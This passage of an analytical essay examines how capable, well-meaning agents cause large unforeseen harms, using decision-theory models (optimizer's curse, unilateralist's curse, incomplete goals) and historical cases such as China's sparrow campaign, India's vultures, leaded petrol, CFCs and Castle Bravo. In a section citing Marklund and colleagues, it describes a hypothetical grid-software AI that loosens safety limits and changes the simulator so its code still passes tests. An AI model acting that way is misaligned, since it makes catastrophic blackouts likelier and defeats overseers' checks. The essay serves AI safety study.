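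Jonas did not measure the gap between power and foresight, and it may not always widen. Forecasting has improved, and some technologies, such as satellites, mostly help people see what they are doing. His advice about disasters is also hard to apply when refusing a technology could be disastrous. A more precise argument for the worry needs to explain how good aims and limited knowledge combine to produce harm.

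### A bill that arrives in year 30

Suppose a project yields 10 units of benefit a year for five years, starting now, and then costs 200 units in year 30. Altogether it loses 150. A short-sighted agent that gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before sees something else. The benefits are worth

10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ 41

and the cost is only 200 × 0.9³⁰, or about 8.5. The agent approves the project even though it has predicted the cost exactly.

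| Weight of each year relative to the one before | Benefits | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 41.0 | 8.5 | +32.5 |
| 0.95 | 45.2 | 42.9 | +2.3 |
| 0.97 | 47.1 | 80.2 | −33.1 |
| 1.00 | 50.0 | 200.0 | −150.0 |

Even an agent that discounts by a mild-looking 5% a year would go ahead.

Discounting is sometimes reasonable. If all the amounts are money, and the agent can invest the early gains at a return that matches its discount factor of 0.9 (about 11% a year), they grow to about 966 by year 30, nearly five times the bill. But this defence works only if someone sets the money aside and if money can make up for the harm, which it can't when the harm is a death or an extinction.

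An agent can make the same mistake without discounting if it leaves out everything it can't forecast in detail, which gives year 30 a weight of zero. Uncertainty does not justify this. A 30% chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 60, which is more than the 50 the agent stands to gain. It should go ahead only if the chance is below 25%. Chaos may prevent the agent from forecasting the weather on the day of the loss, but the agent can often still estimate how likely the loss is.

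Feedback doesn't help much either, because it arrives so late. Suppose the agent starts one such project every year. For 30 years it sees only gains, which come to 50 units a year from the fifth year on. Then the first project causes its harm. Even if the agent understands its mistake at once and starts no more projects, it has already started 30, and the rest will cause another 5,800 units of harm. A more capable agent that started ten projects a year would have set ten times as much harm in motion before it got its first warning.

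### Draining what the goal leaves out

An agent that plans far ahead can still do damage if its model is incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a closely related case mathematically, in which a person cares about L features of the world and a robot's goal includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The person always prefers more of each feature, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can increase only if another decreases. The robot keeps changing the world to score higher on its own goal.

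One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value the simple sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of these four numbers at 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

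The following numbers illustrate what happens if the platform starts out with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the system trades them away evenly.

| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | System's score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Someone who checked the platform partway through would conclude that the goal was working well, and up to then it was. After that, the system's score keeps rising while the designers lose more than they had gained.

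Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes eventually settle, every feature its goal leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve a feature its goal includes. Reaching the lowest level is harmless if that level is tolerable. In the example, the level stops falling at zero because a negative level would use up attention too.

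Their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no such floor. For every level of value to the person, however low, the set of possible states of the world that are at least that good must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If this holds and at least one left-out feature can fall low enough, pursuing an incomplete goal indefinitely will bring the person down to that level or below it. This is true of every incomplete goal that rises with the features it mentions, however the robot pursues it.

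The condition typically holds when people care less about each extra unit of a feature the more of it they already have. The first hour of sleep a night matters more than the ninth, so an agent that keeps trading sleep for income will eventually do harm. The condition fails if two features draw equally on the same resource and a unit of one is always worth as much as a unit of the other. The agent can then shift everything from one to the other, and the person loses nothing.

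This model concerns a badly stated goal, but the arithmetic also applies to a well-meaning agent that doesn't know about some things people value. The AI that runs a chemical plant uses the river to carry away waste because this raises output and, as far as the AI knows, does no harm.

People can limit the damage by changing the goal as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume here that the robot doesn't waste resources, so it reduces one feature only to improve another. If its goal names the features people currently value most for the resources they take, its first steps make people better off. People must replace the goal before the robot goes too far, so this works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react, which is much the same condition as Wiener's. The robot could also hold constant everything its goal leaves out, which is the idea behind penalties for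 side effects, but it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

A small error in the goal can have a large effect even when the goal leaves nothing out. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a very valuable end through a useful intermediate step, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. If the goal gives even a little credit for being at the intermediate step, the agent gets a higher average score by staying there and never reaching the end. Similarly, a charity that slightly rewarded its staff for the size of its reserves could keep raising money for a hospital without ever building it.

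### The option that looks best

An agent can also go wrong even when its model leaves nothing out and its estimates are right on average. Suppose it compares ten equally good options, and each estimate contains a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, which is usually one it has overestimated. On average, it overestimates the chosen option by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error. With 100 options the figure is about 2.5, and with a million it is about 4.9.

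Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a term from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. According to their 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, when an agent chooses among three equally good options, the chosen one turns out worse than expected by 0.85 standard deviations on average. When the true values are further apart, the agent finds the best option more often and is less disappointed.

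| Gap between the options' true values, in standard deviations of the error | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the original paper they had put the disappointment for a gap of 1 at only 0.22, because of an error in their simulation.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the curse makes an agent too optimistic but doesn't make it choose badly. If all ten options are equally good, picking the one that looks best does no harm. Gelman and two colleagues studied the same problem in decision trees, where chance decides which situation an agent will face and the agent then takes the option that looks best. The value of the tree is an average over the possible situations, and it is too high because the estimate for each situation is too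 high. When an agent adds up the steps of a plan instead, the optimism accumulates. If a plan has ten steps and the agent takes the best-looking of ten equally good options at each, it overrates the plan by about 15 standard deviations. Without the selection, random errors over ten steps would usually add up to only about 3 standard deviations, in either direction.

This kind of overconfidence leads to harm when the agent could have done nothing instead. Suppose every option the agent considers would do harm, with a value of −1, doing nothing has a value of 0, and the errors in the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If the agent considers one option, there is a 16% chance that it will look beneficial. With ten options, the chance that at least one looks beneficial is 82%, and with 100 it is practically certain. A more inventive agent is therefore more likely to make this mistake,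 because it can think of more options.

Picking the option with the highest estimated value also favours actions the agent doesn't understand. Suppose the agent compares ten familiar options, each worth 1, with ten unfamiliar ones, each worth 0. If the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar options and 1 for the unfamiliar ones, it will choose an unfamiliar option about three times in four.

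An agent that knows about the curse can correct for it by moving each estimate toward a typical value, and moving the least reliable estimates furthest. If the unfamiliar options' true values typically differ by about 0.5, and the agent's errors are about 1, it should count only a fifth of any apparent advantage. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which do this systematically. With the right assumptions, the agent is no longer disappointed on average. But it has to know how large its errors are, and it can't account for effects it has never thought of. A production process may look cheap because its worst effects fall on something nobody measures, so searching for the cheapest process tends to select ones that do unmeasured harm.

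### One actor out of twenty

Selection can also cause this trouble when many agents each consider the same action. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group whose members care only about the common good, and any one of them can start an initiative that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should.

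Suppose 20 laboratories could each release a dangerous organism's genome in the belief that it will help medicine. The release would do more harm than good, and each laboratory has a 10% chance of misjudging this. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

With five laboratories the chance would be 41%, and with fifty more than 99%. The average laboratory is quite reliable, but the most optimistic one decides what happens. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, in which the winner may have paid too much, having valued the item more highly than everyone else did.

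The paper's remedy is for agents to give weight to what the rest of the group thinks. If the 20 laboratories agreed to follow a majority vote, the group would err only if at least 11 of them made the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and acting alone can indeed lead to better results. Suppose the release would do a lot of good, but each of the 20 laboratories has only a 10% chance of recognising this. If they act independently, there is an 88% chance that the world gets the benefit. If they vote, it almost certainly doesn't. Which rule is better depends on whether agents more often overlook harms or benefits, how bad the worst mistakes are, and whether others can undo them. The other laboratories can correct a wrong result that one of them publishes, but they can't withdraw a genome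 from the internet.

The figure of 88% also assumes that the agents err independently. If 20 copies of one AI system made the decision from the same information, they would probably all be right or all be wrong. The chance that any copy went ahead would then be close to 10%, but if one did, all 20 would. The copies would be safer than independent agents if a single release is irreversible, but they might not be if the harm grows with each agent that takes part, as it does when agents use up a shared water supply.

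### Why large unplanned changes tend to be bad

So far these calculations have assumed that the unforeseen effect is harmful. But as Merton warned, some unplanned effects are welcome. A company that trains its staff well, for example, also helps their next employers. So it isn't obvious why a powerful agent's unplanned effects should be bad overall, rather than good about as often.

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher gave one reason in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), where he explained why large mutations rarely help an organism. He represented the organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait, and the best combination of traits as another point at a distance d. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and helps if the organism ends up closer to the best point.

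If θ is the angle between the mutation's direction and the direction of the best point, the squared distance after the step is

d² + r² − 2dr cos θ.

This is less than d² only if cos θ is greater than r/2d. When there are many dimensions, a random direction is almost always close to a right angle with any direction chosen beforehand. More exactly, cos θ approximately follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. The probability that the step helps is therefore about

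1 − Φ(r√n/2d),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For n = 100 this gives the following figures.

| Size of step, r | Chance of helping when d = 1 | Chance of helping when d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 1 | practically none | 31% |

A tiny random change to an organism is nearly as likely to help as to harm, but a large one almost always harms if the organism is already close to its best state. Fisher compared this to focusing a microscope. When the image is nearly sharp, a slight random adjustment has a fair chance of improving it, but a large one has hardly any.

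In the analogy to society, the dimensions stand for the many things people care about, and the step stands for an unplanned change. The analogy works best where people and other living things have adapted to present conditions. Farmers plant crops that suit the usual rainfall, and engineers build ports for the present sea level. If rainfall changes a lot in either direction, or the sea rises or falls by two metres, many of those crops and ports become unsuitable at the same time.

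It works less well where the world is far from the best it could be. People who live in poverty or with untreated diseases may have much more to gain from change, and judging by the right-hand column of the table, even fairly large random changes might then help nearly half the time. Nobody knows how to measure d for a whole society, but it is probably small in some respects, such as the composition of the air, and large in others.

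The side effects of an agent's actions also depend on the purpose it chose them for, so they aren't random steps. They may be less harmful than random steps if laws and customs have already removed the most harmful ways of pursuing that purpose, or more harmful if the agent gains by using up whatever its model leaves out.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the danger comes from pursuing the wrong goal competently, and that random behaviour is fairly safe. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller will just fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal could change the world beyond recognition. The paper's more practical example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a goal based on the number of outages and the results of simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because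 protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading looks dangerous. To reduce outages, the AI loosens the limits that trigger these shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. This makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. An AI that wrote random code would struggle to get any change accepted.

They also prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely. The bound is

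(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))] bits.

Here V is the lowest acceptable average value of the results, and v is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The agent's average chance of being able to bring about whichever single outcome is easiest, over the environments it might face, is p. A small p raises the requirement because the goal has to rank many alternatives correctly in case the agent can't bring about the best ones.

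Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound is that high only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte. The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, although an agent that learns that people dislike one flood can infer that they will dislike the next. They consider a simplified form of such learning and expect the problem to remain, but leave a fuller treatment to later work.

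Random behaviour is also safe only when the agent lacks direct access to anything dangerous. In the grid example, reviewers check the AI's code before it can affect the electricity supply. An agent that controlled the circuit breakers directly might cause a blackout by switching them at random. It therefore seems that a powerful agent can do harm either by blundering into a large change, as in Fisher's model, or by skilfully pursuing an aim that leaves something out. The second agent will usually cause a larger change, because it keeps pushing in the same direction.

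### Do unforeseen effects cancel out?

One objection to this argument comes from chaos. If tiny differences grow exponentially, every choice changes the future enormously, even the choice to do nothing, so no agent can avoid unforeseen effects by being careful. Perhaps these effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out on average and an agent can ignore them.

Almost any act can affect which people meet and which children they have, so its foreseeable results are a tiny fraction of the total. Philosophers discuss this as part of the problem of cluelessness. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit who spares a woman whose descendants, a hundred generations later, include Hitler. Lenman doubted that anyone could dismiss the unforeseeable results by assuming that they cancel out. He took our ignorance of them to be a serious problem for the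 view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defended the cancelling argument for some cases. If you help someone across the road, you may delay a driver and so change which child that driver later conceives. That child might become a tyrant, but so might the child who would otherwise have been born, and you have no more reason to expect one than the other. The expected value of these unforeseen effects is therefore zero, even though the effects are huge.

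The same reasoning applies to chaos in the weather. A butterfly flapping its wings changes which storms occur next year, but it doesn't make storms more common or more violent. Fisher's model doesn't imply that every small act is harmful. Its random steps are bad on average because they move the organism away from a state it would otherwise have stayed in, whereas the weather would have changed unpredictably with or without the butterfly.

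Emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide changes which storms occur, and those effects plausibly cancel out. But it also raises average temperatures, and an agent that leaves this out of its model makes an error that doesn't cancel out, however unpredictable the weather is.

A small harm that an agent repeats with every action can be hard to notice in any single action and still dominate the total. Suppose each action has a random side effect of +1 or −1, with equal chances, and also does a hidden harm of 0.1. After one action, the hidden harm is a tenth the size of the random effect. Over N actions, the random effects partly cancel and typically add up to about √N, while the hidden harm adds up to 0.1N, which is larger once N exceeds 100.

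| Number of actions | Typical size of the random total | Hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

A person who acts a few dozen times might reasonably ignore the hidden harm, but an AI system that acts a million times or a company that sells a million copies of a product can't. Repetition also makes the harm easier to detect, since 10,000 observations would clearly reveal an average effect of 0.1. But someone has to measure the right thing, and if the harm takes 30 years to appear, the observations come too late.

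Greaves also described cases in which the cancelling argument fails even though the agent has thought about the long-term effects. Someone who pays for malaria nets will save children's lives, and may also change the size of the population, which could be good or bad for later generations. There are specific reasons on each side, and they don't mirror each other as the two possible children do. The person has no obvious way to weigh these reasons and can't justifiably assume that they balance. A well-meaning agent with great power would face many such decisions with much larger effects. Better forecasting might settle some of them, but for the rest the agent would have to act without knowing whether its help would do more good than harm.

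## Historical harms from actions with unforeseen effects

Over the past century, people have caused very large-scale harm several times without meaning to hurt anyone. Economists have estimated the number of deaths in two of these cases.

### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1955, while China's government was drafting a plan for agriculture, farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating their grain. Mao added sparrows to a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. In 1958 millions of state employees and volunteers began destroying nests, breaking eggs and banging pots and pans to keep the birds from resting until they died of exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

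Adult sparrows eat grain, but insects make up as much as 70 to 80% of what their chicks eat. Mao went ahead with the campaign even though biologists had pointed this out beforehand. Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had cited Frederick the Great of Prussia, who tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds.

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimated the damage by comparing counties. If killing sparrows damaged crops, harvests should have fallen most where the birds had been most common. Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so they used modern bird sightings and data on climate, soil and elevation to score how well each county suited sparrows. They took harvest figures for 610 rural counties from local histories compiled in the 1990s, when officials no longer had much reason to exaggerate.

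Before China's campaign to kill sparrows, harvests had followed broadly similar paths in counties that were more and less suitable for the birds. From 1958 to 1961, each standard deviation of extra suitability went with an additional loss of 5.3% of average rice output and 8.7% of average wheat output. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did not show this pattern. Frank and colleagues calculate that the campaign caused 19.6% of the crop losses during the Great Famine of 1959 to 1961.

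Grain quotas made the losses deadlier. The government took more grain from the counties that had suited sparrows, probably because it expected the campaign to have raised their harvests. In 1960 a vice premier was still claiming that yields were growing steadily. That year the average death rate was 34 per 1,000 people, and the half of counties that best suited sparrows had about 13 more deaths per 1,000 than the other half, after allowing for earlier differences. Over three years the campaign killed an estimated 1.95 million people, or 6.5% of the famine's deaths. Frank and colleagues think the loss of the sparrows would probably not have killed so many people without the quotas.

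The estimate of lost crops is more reliable than the death toll. A comparison of the two halves of the counties over the whole period from 1958 to 1961 shows a clear rise in deaths, but the estimate based on the full suitability score is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The death toll also assumes that deaths rose in proportion to suitability. No one kept county records of insect outbreaks, so the evidence linking sparrows to harvests is indirect.

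Mao stopped the killing of sparrows in spring 1960, about two years after it began, and replaced them with bedbugs on the list of pests. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though this is hard to verify. Rice and wheat harvests had recovered by about 1965.

If the estimate is even roughly right, people can cause mass death without malice or long-range forecasts. The organisers only had to get people to kill the sparrows in front of them. No one could have predicted which fields the locusts would strike in 1960, but biologists could recognise the danger because they knew that sparrows feed insects to their young.

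### India's vultures

In the early 1990s diclofenac, a common human painkiller, became cheap in India after its patent expired. Farmers, without direction from any central planner, gave it to their cattle to relieve pain. The drug was safe for people and cattle, but vultures that ate the carcasses of treated animals developed kidney failure and died within weeks. India may once have had 50 million vultures. Within a few years more than 95% had died, and only a few thousand remain.

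Vultures can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes, and their stomach acid kills most of the bacteria they swallow. Once they were gone, carcasses rotted in fields and dumps or ended up in rivers. Dogs and rats ate some of the flesh, but they leave much of it behind and spread disease.

In *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, Frank and Sudarshan (2024) compared districts whose habitat suited vultures with districts where few had lived. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends until 1993 and then diverged. From 2000 to 2005, the vulture districts had 0.48 more deaths per 1,000 people each year than expected from the comparison districts, an increase of 4.7%. Frank and Sudarshan estimated 104,386 extra deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people. Applying 0.48 per 1,000 to all 430 million would give about twice that number, so the estimate presumably covers only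 people in the vulture districts.

Other evidence supports this explanation. Deaths rose more in places with more livestock and in towns, which often have carcass dumps on their outskirts. National sales of rabies vaccine rose after 1996. Levels of faecal bacteria in water more than doubled in towns in the vulture districts, compared with towns elsewhere.

The main result comes from the 153 districts with complete records. When Frank and Sudarshan use a larger sample of up to 324 districts and allow for separate trends in each state, the estimate falls to between 0.16 and 0.26 deaths per 1,000 and is too imprecise to rule out zero. The increase in deaths in towns remains clear, at about 0.6 per 1,000. The evidence that people died because the vultures disappeared is therefore fairly strong, but the national death toll is uncertain.

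Ornithologists had noticed the vultures' decline by 1996, but they suspected a new disease, pesticides or deliberate poisoning. Researchers identified diclofenac as the cause only in 2004, ten years after farmers began using it. India banned its veterinary use in 2006, yet surveys up to 2018 found that farmers were still using it, sometimes buying doses meant for people. Vultures don't breed until they are five and lay only one or two eggs a year, and the population has not recovered.

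Nobody had a particular reason to suspect diclofenac in 1994. But Frank and Sudarshan suggest that India might have avoided the vulture collapse if it had tested new chemicals on keystone species, the animals an ecosystem most depends on. Feeding a few captive vultures meat containing the drug would have revealed the danger within weeks.

### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, an American engineer and chemist, helped introduce both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1921, while working for General Motors, he found that a lead compound prevented engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. People already knew that lead was poisonous. In 1924, five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died, and dozens more fell ill.

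The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that lead poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public noticed. A government committee examined 252 drivers and garage workers over several months and found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended longer studies, but for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research.

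Henderson's forecast, made decades ahead, was broadly right, although he couldn't have said which children would suffer or how badly. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points each, or 824 million points in total. According to the UN Environment Programme, ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure is rough, but even a tenth of it would add up, within two decades, to more deaths than the sparrow campaign is estimated to have caused.

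When CFCs were introduced, nobody warned that they were dangerous. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that were poisonous or flammable, and Midgley and his colleagues found replacements that were neither. In 1930 he demonstrated this by inhaling some of the gas and blowing out a candle with it. But CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because the reaction doesn't use up the atom. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer.

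No one understood this chemistry in 1930. As late as 1973 James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger the following year. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was forming in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. According to a 2022 UN assessment, Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level in about 2066, nearly 140 years after chemists first proposed CFCs as refrigerants.

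### The bomb that was too powerful

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a possible range of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The mistake concerned lithium, which has two common isotopes. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, which then fuses with deuterium and releases energy. Lithium-6 made up 40% of the lithium in the fuel, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The designers assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. But the explosion produced neutrons fast enough to split lithium-7 as well, which made more tritium. The range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed only for errors in the reactions the designers had included, so it did not cover this one.

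Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) describe Castle Bravo as the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, and about 665 residents received excessive doses of radiation before or during evacuation. The fallout also poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Researchers estimate that radiation accounts for more than half of the cancers expected among the exposed people of Rongelap Atoll.

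The designers of Castle Bravo discovered their error almost immediately, but they could not undo the fallout. The case differs from lead and CFCs because the harm came from a single irreversible step, so quick feedback arrived too late to help. Measuring beforehand how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons could have revealed the problem.

### Could the atmosphere have caught fire?

Physicists on the same weapons programme had considered a much worse possibility in 1942. Edward Teller realised that an atomic bomb would create temperatures like those at the centre of the sun. If this heat made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the fusion heated the surrounding air enough to continue, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would lead the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*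 recounts that Teller also took the problem to Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion. They concluded that the air would not ignite, and the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, confirmed this.

Teller and two colleagues wrote up a version of the argument in 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose. Since no one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, they assumed that a reaction was about as likely as the size of the nuclei allowed. They also assumed that each reaction released as much energy as it plausibly could. Hot electrons would radiate energy, and most of it would escape because air is transparent to this radiation. Even with these pessimistic assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

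The margin was narrowest at extremely high temperatures, so they asked what it would take to reach them. Air could sustain the reaction only if the hot region was large enough to keep the energy its reactions produced, which meant a sphere about 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to the most dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

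These physicists looked for an upper limit on what could happen rather than an exact prediction, and chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. The designers of Castle Bravo instead made a best estimate, which can understate a danger as easily as overstate it when something is left out. An agent can therefore sometimes rule out a disaster even when it can't predict the result of its action.

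But even an upper limit is reliable only if the people calculating it have considered the right processes. Teller and his colleagues admitted in 1946 that some less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. Later research strengthened their conclusion. By 1979 physicists had calculated that igniting the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and about twenty times as much deuterium as the oceans contain.

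*Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* says that calculations at Los Alamos disproved the theory that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and it rejects the common popular account of Trinity as a gamble with everyone's lives. This seems mostly right about the physics, but physicists knew less in 1945 than they do now.

### Dangers that appear only on use

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that the atmosphere had been flammable and that the physicists had overlooked this as easily as they later overlooked lithium-7. Human history would then have ended in 1945. He uses the example to introduce the "Type-0 vulnerability", a technology with a hidden risk so severe that discovering the technology would, by default, devastate civilisation by accident.

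His definition excludes disasters caused by rivalry. In a Type-0 case, the people responsible would choose to use the technology even if they were well coordinated, because they believed the benefits outweighed the costs. If the physicists had calculated a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. His cleaner example of a Type-0 case is a physics experiment that turns ordinary matter into a different form called strange matter, in a reaction that spreads until it has destroyed the planet.

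Bostrom says that analysis puts the chance of this at a completely negligible level, but that a hidden flaw in the analysis is far more likely than the event itself would be if the analysis were right. Let p be the risk if an analysis is sound, f the chance that it has a serious flaw, and q the risk if it does. The overall risk is then

(1 − f)p + fq.

Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the risk when the analysis is flawed is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure.

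Castle Bravo shows that expert calculations can have serious flaws, but we can't infer from it how often calculations like the one for Trinity are flawed. Independent arguments can also lower f, the chance of such a flaw. For particle accelerators, physicists can point to cosmic rays, which have struck planets and stars at high energies for billions of years without destroying them. There is no comparable natural record for a new kind of organism or an untested chemical.

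### How often large interventions go wrong

We can't use these cases to estimate how often well-meant interventions cause disasters, because researchers study them for how badly they turned out. Many large interventions have gone very well. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease was still killing about two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Each year without smallpox may have saved as many people as the sparrow campaign killed in total.

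Like the sparrow campaign, the smallpox campaign aimed to eliminate an organism from a whole territory. But the smallpox virus infects only people, so no crop or other species depended on it. As a side effect of its eradication, countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox, which left younger people less protected against mpox, a related disease. However, mpox has killed far fewer people than smallpox did.

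Biological pest control comes closer to providing a base rate, because researchers have kept long lists of the species people released. The cane toad is its most notorious failure. In 1935 Australians imported about 100 toads, bred them, and began releasing thousands of their young to eat beetles in sugar cane. The toads failed to control the beetles, spread across the north of the country, and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them.

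Most releases have gone better. Suckling and Sforza (2014) reviewed 512 insects, mites and other organisms released to control weeds, and found no known significant harm to other plants from more than 99% of them. Hawkins and Marino (1997) found records of native species being attacked by 16% of the parasitic insects released in North America to control other insects. For a comparison from medicine, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010.

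| Intervention | Number | Known unwanted effects |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms released against weeds | 512 | Significant harm to other plants: under 1% |
| Parasitic insects released in North America | 313 | Attacks on native species: 16% |
| New drugs approved in the United States | 222 | Later safety warning or withdrawal: 32%; withdrawal alone: about 1% |

These rates can't simply be applied to a powerful agent's actions. An attack on a native insect may do no lasting damage, and a drug that needs a new warning may still save many lives. The lowest rates also come from interventions that people screened carefully. Before releasing an insect to control a weed, researchers usually test whether the insect will feed on related plants. Mao rejected that kind of caution. Screening can also miss harms that nobody tests for. Diclofenac had passed its tests for people, but those tests didn't cover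 its effect on vultures.

A small chance of harm adds up over many attempts, as with the 20 laboratories that could each release a genome. If each new intervention independently has a 1% chance of doing serious harm, an agent that tries 100 has a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once, and one that tries 1,000 should expect to do so about ten times. The successes may still outweigh the failures, as eradicating smallpox outweighs many mistakes like introducing cane toads, but only if no failure is too large to recover from.

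### From millions of deaths to everyone

None of these accidents came close to ending civilisation. The world had about three billion people in 1960, so the sparrow campaign would have had to be roughly 1,500 times deadlier to kill everyone. It also depended on one government's orders, and people elsewhere could still grow and send food. Lead and CFCs spread around the world, but they did their damage slowly enough for governments to act.

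The historical record is decent evidence that unforeseen effects rarely kill as much as a tenth of humanity when people act with the powers they have had so far. People could have survived an accident of that size, and if such accidents were common, we would probably know of one. The absence of an accident that killed everyone is less reassuring, because nobody would be left to record it. The record is also much weaker evidence about an agent that could change the air, the oceans or living things faster and more thoroughly than people have.

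The harm from CFCs could also have been much worse. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry might have developed compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone almost 100 times as effectively as chlorine. He thought that a catastrophic ozone hole would then have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it. Even that might not have ended civilisation. The chemists who chose chlorine were looking for a safe refrigerant, and in 1930 they had no way of knowing how their choice would affect the ozone layer.

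## Side effects and short-sighted behaviour in AI systems

The chemists who developed CFCs tested them for flammability and toxicity, the dangers they already knew about. People who give tasks to AI systems have a similar problem, because it is much easier to say what they want done than to list everything they want left alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls this the problem of negative side effects. In its example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot will knock over the vase whenever that is quicker. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything else the robot might damage.

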